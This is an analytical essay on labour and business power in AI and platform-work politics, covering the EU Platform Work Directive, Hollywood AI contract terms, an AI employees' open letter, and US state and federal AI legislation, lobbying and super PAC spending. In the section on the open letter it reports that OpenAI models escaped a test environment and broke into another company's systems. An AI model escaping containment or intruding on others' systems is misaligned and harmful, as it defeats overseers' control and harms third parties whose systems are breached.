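Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries complied by the deadline", 2026). About ten other countries had finished their consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

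*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December. Simet and Bacciarelli work for Human Rights Watch, which wants governments to move faster. Germany's upper house had called on the government to produce a bill and suggested requiring delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this idea because German delivery companies can use subcontractors to avoid being the employer.

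Delay favours the companies, which can keep treating workers as self-employed in the meantime. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that miss a deadline, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Late laws may also be weak. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, Stawiska (2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to use the platform work directive to loosen existing labour law. In Greece, fourteen delivery unions have submitted their own demands for the national law (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*).

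### What the theory explains about the two fights

| | Proposition 22 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies $204 million, unions $16 million | Seven companies declared about €2 million a year for all their EU lobbying |
| Workers' main allies | Other unions and community groups | European unions, left-wing MEPs and the Commission's employment department |
| Route | A popular vote, after the companies had lost in the legislature | Commission, Parliament and Council, then 27 national laws |
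| Result | Drivers became contractors | A presumption of employment that most countries have yet to introduce |

The sums are not directly comparable, since one pays for a single advertising campaign and the other for a year of office work. But they differ in scale because the political routes open to companies were different. In California, five companies could turn capital into television advertisements within months, and the state constitution let them take the dispute to the voters. No company can put an EU directive to a popular vote, so extra money would have bought more meetings and studies at most. Korpi's claim that capital is easy to concentrate and convert explains the California result well, provided that researchers also consider how the rules allow companies to use money.

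His claim that workers gain by moving a dispute from the market into politics fits Proposition 22 less well. Each voter had one vote, and the workers lost. Most voters were customers, not drivers, and many may have feared higher fares or longer waits, as Culpepper and Thelen's idea of platform power suggests. Some drivers also preferred to be self-employed. Inferring workers' interests from their position in the labour market can miss such divisions.

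The theory better explains what happened afterwards. In both places, the winners turned a temporary advantage into a rule that would outlast it. The companies got their seven-eighths requirement, and the unions got a directive that obliges reluctant governments to act. Neither rule fully protected the winners, because the drivers have since gained a union and the governments have been late in complying.

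### AI in contracts and state laws

Hollywood's writers and actors had much more structural power than couriers. About 11,500 screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined them in July. Together they stopped most American film and television production for months. Pay was the largest issue, but both unions also wanted limits on AI.

Under the writers' contract, AI cannot be credited as a writer, and AI-generated text does not count as source material. Counting it as source material would have reduced a writer's pay and credit. A studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material, and it cannot make them use AI. The actors' contract requires consent for a digital replica, with a reasonably specific description of its use. If a studio uses the replica for scenes the actor did not film, it must pay for the days the actor would have worked. Before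 using a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one, the studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

Neither contract settled whether studios could train AI on existing scripts and performances. The unions won more control over how studios used AI on their members' current work, which they could stop by striking, than on past work, which the studios already owned. One would expect this if structural power was decisive. The strikes also cost the members months of income.

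SAG-AFTRA then got part of its contract written into law. In 2024 California passed AB 2602, which lets performers escape vague contract clauses on digital replicas if they signed without a lawyer or union representing them. The law protects performers the union's contract does not cover.

Unions have had less success with general rules on automated management. California's Senate Bill 7 (SB 7), which the California Labor Federation sponsored in 2025, would have required employers in every industry to tell workers about automated systems used in decisions about them. It would also have barred employers from relying on such a system alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. He objected that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools, and he wanted to see how the state privacy agency's new rules worked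 first.

Newsom had signed the drivers' bargaining law ten days before he vetoed SB 7. Uber and Lyft had agreed to the drivers' law, while business groups opposed SB 7, and the federation could offer them nothing comparable to the insurance cut. This difference may explain the veto, though Newsom might simply have thought SB 7 badly drafted. Employers' consent is not always necessary, since AB 701, a 2021 law on warehouse work quotas, passed despite business opposition. But that law regulated only one practice in one industry, so it cost other employers little.

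European platform workers have since gained, at least in law, the protection that SB 7 would have given Californians. Regulators can also act without a new labour law. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

### Scarce skills without a union

AI researchers have more marketplace power than almost any other workers, but they have mostly used it to negotiate their own pay. On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

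The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

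The letter contained no threat, unlike a strike notice, and employers were among those who signed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The companies had their own reason to want government help, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. Workers who strike alone face a similar one, but they solve it by organising, whereas the companies were asking the government to solve theirs.

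OpenAI responded in a statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world might one day need to pace AI and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training, but Congress has not passed it.

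The letter may not have caused the events that followed it. Amodei had signed it, so he presumably held similar views already, and the break-in had alarmed the companies before the letter appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. By Dahl's measure, then, the employees could have had little power even if they got much of what they wanted.

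A better test would be a demand that employers resisted. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies had made one in an earlier letter, urging their companies not to give in to military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. But signing a letter takes little effort, and employers can ignore it unless they think the signatories might leave or stop work.

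Researchers who want to use this power may not have it for long. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. If AI also takes over more of the research, the companies will depend less on the people asking for a slower pace.

### Can unions bargain over privacy and safety?

Korpi's theory depends on two sides with conflicting interests, which a shared danger does not create. Privacy does not look like a class issue, since a data leak can harm a company director as well as a cleaner, and Ruohonen argued that nobody can bargain over it collectively. AI safety seems to fit the theory even less well, since an uncontrollable AI system would threaten employers and employees alike.

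Many disputes about data and AI take place at work. Employers decide what to record about their staff and which software to use to evaluate them, and unions can bargain over both. Hollywood unions have negotiated contract terms on AI. In Germany, works councils elected by employees already have a legal say in the introduction of technology that can monitor staff.

Power resources theory could also include privacy groups as actors, as it did women's movements after the feminist criticism that Campillo and Sola describe. But members of privacy groups do not supply labour that a technology company needs, so they cannot strike, and in their case the theory adds less to an ordinary comparison of groups' resources.

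Unions imperfectly represent people outside their membership. The actors' contract protects actors but not the people whose photographs train an image generator. In California, drivers gained bargaining rights in a deal that reduced insurance cover for people hurt in accidents, and no union represented those people in the negotiations. Olson would have expected this from an organisation that represents only a small part of society.

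AI safety could become a subject of bargaining if employees asked for something specific that their employer did not want to give, such as the right to refuse work on a model that has failed a safety test. Their interests would then conflict with the company's over cost and delay, even though both feared the same disaster. Enough researchers would have to refuse together to win such a demand, since the company could replace one or two.

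## Money, voters and divided firms in US AI legislation

The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" appealed to a federal government that had no general law on advanced AI models. States began writing their own laws in 2024, and parts of the industry responded by asking Congress to override them. Companies spent heavily on both sides, so the dispute is a useful test of how money affects legislation when business is divided.

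### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audits

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken it, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

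Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Lindblom would see structural power here, since an industry does not need to threaten a governor who has so much of it to lose. But the companies had also lobbied hard, and Newsom's stated objection might have been enough by itself, so the veto alone cannot show which of these mattered.

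Three states have since passed laws on large AI developers:

| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

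Wiener wrote SB 53 as a narrower successor to his vetoed bill, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. New York's legislature passed a tougher RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul and legislators negotiated these changes after the public votes, when Culpepper would expect companies to do better. Hochul may also simply have wanted the two states' rules to match.

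SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so it was a better outcome for them than SB 1047 but a worse one than having no state laws. Illinois has since adopted annual audits, which Newsom had rejected as part of SB 1047, so the laws have not steadily become weaker. Illinois was the first state to require such audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

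### The 99–1 vote

Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, would have removed all these rules at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Pre-emption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

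Pluralists can fairly cite this vote as evidence for their view. The moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians' organisations. Few could match the technology companies' money, but they had public office, legal expertise and public sympathy. They also objected for different reasons. Governors wanted to protect their states' authority, for example, while musicians wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices.

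The vote count, however, makes the dispute look more one-sided than it was. Days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a five-year moratorium with exceptions, but she then proposed removing it altogether. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it too. Many of the 99 senators who voted for removal were probably what Dahl called chameleons, who join the majority once they can see which side will win. The moratorium may have failed because a handful of Republicans withdrew their support.

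Supporters of pre-emption soon tried again, but Republican leaders failed to put it in the annual defence bill in late 2025. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

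Korpi's theory helps explain these repeated attempts. A company with permanent lobbyists can lose in the Senate and turn to the White House a few months later, while a broad coalition has to reassemble each time. So far the coalition has done so. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would set a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

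### Lobbyists in Washington

OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and more than 450 in 2023. By 2025 more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, had reported lobbying on AI at least once, up nearly 170 per cent in three years, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. This count gives a lobbyist who mentioned AI in a single report the same weight as one who worked on nothing else.

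Software and services companies accounted for only 30 per cent of these lobbyists. The others worked for industries such as health care, media, finance, manufacturing and defence, which often buy AI systems or fear competition from them. A film studio and a model developer may want opposite copyright rules, so the growth in lobbying does not mean that one side has grown.

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Sludge (2026) reports that eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying that year, but that figure covers all subjects, including tax and trade. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

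The leading AI developers still spend fairly little on lobbying. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million in 2025 and Anthropic $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, while the eleven large companies averaged about $9.5 million. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in a year, but the company favours stricter rules than much of the industry.

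### Two campaign networks

Both sides also spent money through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future and Public First, the two largest networks, each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
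| Main known donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investor Ron Conway | Anthropic, through a linked non-profit, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Announced budget | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | $50 million |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave money to the non-profit on the condition that it would not use the gifts for elections. The condition may make little practical difference, because money for research or advertising about policy frees the network's other donations for campaigns.

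Leading the Future's announced budget was a poor guide to what it could spend. By April 2026, it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). By mid-October they had spent $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). The main group had received no new donations in the previous quarter. It had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Public records therefore cannot fully explain the gap between what the network announced and what it spent.

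Another reason for the gap is that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. The withdrawal is better evidence of AI employees' power than their open letter is, because Brockman wanted to give the money. OpenAI could not easily replace the employees who were angry with him.

Leading the Future did not have the overwhelming financial advantage that its launch had suggested. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, attributes a little over $29 million of direct spending by late October to groups that promote AI. The two counts may classify groups differently, but the industry's side probably spent less than half of the total. Because both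 sides had substantial funding, the midterms provide little evidence of how a rich industry would do against opponents with no money.

### The races they entered

The newsletter Transformer, which supports stricter AI rules, judged the day after the election that industry groups had fallen flat while safety groups "won big". In that analysis, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, described South Carolina as the only competitive race that Leading the Future had entered. These were the results in six of the contests with the clearest split between the two sides, or with Public First money in a competitive seat:

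| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
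| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican). You Can Push Back, which mainly works on AI regulation: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

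The figures for the last four races come from Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). White also reports that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed Republican candidates who lost Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

Hashim's verdict fits November better than the whole year. Leading the Future lost its most expensive general election race, and safety groups were on the winning side in Colorado and North Carolina. But Bores, the candidate on whom Public First spent the most, had lost in June. In these six races, groups that wanted stricter rules spent about $2.5 million on the side that finally won and $16 million on the side that lost. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million on winning sides and $5.3 million on losing ones. By this measure the industry did better, although almost nobody thinks it had a good year.

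Besides the South Carolina race, Leading the Future entered a competitive House race in Montana, where its Republican arm spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint. That race was still too close to call the next morning.

### Why wins and losses mislead

The defeat of Bores shows how a group can win a race without gaining much. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and the industry-funded group Leading the Future spent money to keep him out of Congress. But Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so he would probably vote much as Bores would have. Bores said the spending had helped raise the profile of the issue.

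Groups may also support candidates who disagree with them. Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It later spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who was sponsoring an AI "kill switch" bill. Such support may buy access to a politician who is going to win anyway, but a researcher would be wrong to count these victories as support for light regulation.

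Backing likely winners also gives a super PAC a high success rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026). About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

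By Dahl's measure, a group that backs a candidate who would have won anyway has no power over that race. A group that raises a candidate's chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.45 has a power of 0.1, but its win record is likely to look worse than the first group's because its candidate will probably still lose.

The Democratic landslide makes the AI groups' power particularly hard to estimate. By late October, groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while sceptical groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Stan cites a tally by Fortune in which most Republicans backed by either side lost. A wave against Republicans would have improved the sceptics' record even if their advertisements had changed no votes, so Barry would call much of their success luck.

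Industry money may have hurt some candidates. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, called her "Data Center Darline". If the nickname and the donations behind it cost Graham votes, Leading the Future had what Dahl called negative power. The groups seem to have worried about this. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent far more openly in the primaries.

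A super PAC can also influence legislation without changing any election result, if legislators drop a bill because they fear the PAC will target them next. White and Hashim think November's losses weakened this fear. To measure this fear, researchers would have to look at what legislators did before the election. They could compare the AI bills that members in safe and competitive seats sponsored before and after Leading the Future announced its budget, or ask legislative staff which proposals they had abandoned.

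### Worried voters

Brad Carson, the founder of Public First, said he would rather be on a side with $50 million and 85 per cent of public sentiment than on one with $100 million and 15 per cent, NOTUS reported. This is close to Dahl's view that votes can make up for a lack of money, but public sentiment becomes a political resource only if people act on it or politicians expect them to.

Public concern about AI is widespread. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a September poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". People can hold such views for years without using their vote or their time to change policy, so the polls may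 show considerable slack.

AI seems to have decided few people's votes in the congressional elections. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The question was open-ended but counted only one answer, so AI could still have mattered as a second or third concern. Hashim, who would have reason to emphasise AI's importance, also concluded that it had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

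Those ballot measures are the best evidence that slack exists. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of the 41 on the same day. A data centre resembles the metal houses that alarmed New Haven's residents, because people know where it will be and can see how it might affect their bills or their view. The ballot measures also gave them a simple way to stop it. A voter worried about uncontrollable AI has no such measure and has to choose between two candidates who differ on many other subjects.

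Politicians may respond to public concern about AI before voters act on it. Democrats named AI as a priority during the campaign, and the morning after the election Hashim expected a strict federal law within months. He thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto, which gives President Trump a great deal of influence over the bill's content. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) therefore expects the veto to favour light regulation. Democrats also disagree with one another about AI, so public concern does not determine which bill they pass.

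### Companies that ask for rules

At the end of November 2026, some of the companies asked for stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and a way of pacing AI development more generally. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The government could also block training or releases.

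VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that in September Sacks had already dismissed the panic over AI as a political ploy by the largest companies.

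#### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it mainly for its own benefit. Companies can ask the state for subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Politicians supply these in return for votes and money. The public rarely resists because, as in Olson's argument, each person has too little at stake. Stigler accepted that some industries had burdensome rules forced on them but considered these cases exceptional.

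Safety rules can keep out competitors even when they don't single them out. Suppose that audits and evaluators cost every developer $40 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 40 per cent. The burden on small companies depends on whom the law covers. New York's RAISE Act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up would be exempt. A company just above the threshold would spend 8 per cent, which might still discourage it from growing.

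The speed limit could help or hurt the leading company depending on its wording. Suppose company A is 60 days ahead of company B, and a law requires a 60-day wait. A keeps its lead if both companies have to wait, but B catches up if only the first company to reach a new level of capability has to wait.

Critics have pointed out that Anthropic has a lead to protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) noted that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Karpf allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine but did not think the industry should regulate itself.

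Anthropic has applied some of the proposals to itself. It has outside evaluators working inside the company and has begun a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. These steps burden Anthropic and not its competitors, which is evidence of sincerity. But a 14-day wait is a much smaller burden than one of 60 to 90 days, and a company might accept a small disadvantage now to obtain a law that helps it later.

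Sacks is not neutral either. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives of his venture capital firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group. Investors in AI companies could lose money if a law slowed the industry down, so Sacks could have a financial reason for his claim about Anthropic's motives even if it is right.

#### Protagonists and consenters

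In Korpi's terms, Wiener was the protagonist of SB 1047 because he started the campaign for it. Anthropic, which came to accept the bill, was closest to a consenter, and OpenAI was an antagonist. In 2026, OpenAI looks like a consenter to federal rules. Its president had been financing Leading the Future, and its leaders called for limits after its models had escaped a test and the public had become alarmed.

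Anthropic is harder to classify. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and Amodei first called for a slower pace in September 2026, before the election. Both actions suggest a protagonist. But he published the outline of a law about four weeks after the Democrats won both houses, when a federal law already seemed likely. A company in that position might offer its own plan mainly to avoid a worse one, as Korpi's consenters did.

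Even if Anthropic was a protagonist, that would not answer Sacks, because Stigler's theory implies that a company seeking an advantage would also act early, while it can still shape the rules. Korpi's timing test can therefore help show that a company wants a law, but not whether it wants it for safety or for profit.

Some evidence would help to separate the two:

- **The company's own drafts.** If Anthropic asked legislators to extend costly duties to small developers that pose little risk, capture would be more likely. Support for a high revenue threshold would count against it.
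- **Private lobbying.** Letters and meeting notes could reveal whether Anthropic asked for the same things in private as Amodei did in public.
- **The position of smaller rivals.** If the rules were mainly a barrier to competition, start-ups should object more than the largest companies. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders finance Leading the Future, invests in many start-ups, which fits this prediction, but it also has stakes in large AI companies and dislikes regulation more generally.
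- **The effects of the law.** Researchers could compare the number of new developers and the leaders' market shares before and after it took effect.

The last kind of evidence would show more about who benefited than about motives. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. A single company could have both moral and commercial reasons for supporting a law. In the United States, 60 per cent of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, but an executive can be truthful about a danger and still propose a solution that suits their business.

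A bill that made only the leading developer wait would be a stronger test. If Anthropic supported such a bill while ahead, it would be giving up its lead, and Sacks's accusation would be hard to defend. If Anthropic opposed the bill, both explanations would remain possible, because a company that feared a careless competitor would also want everyone to wait.
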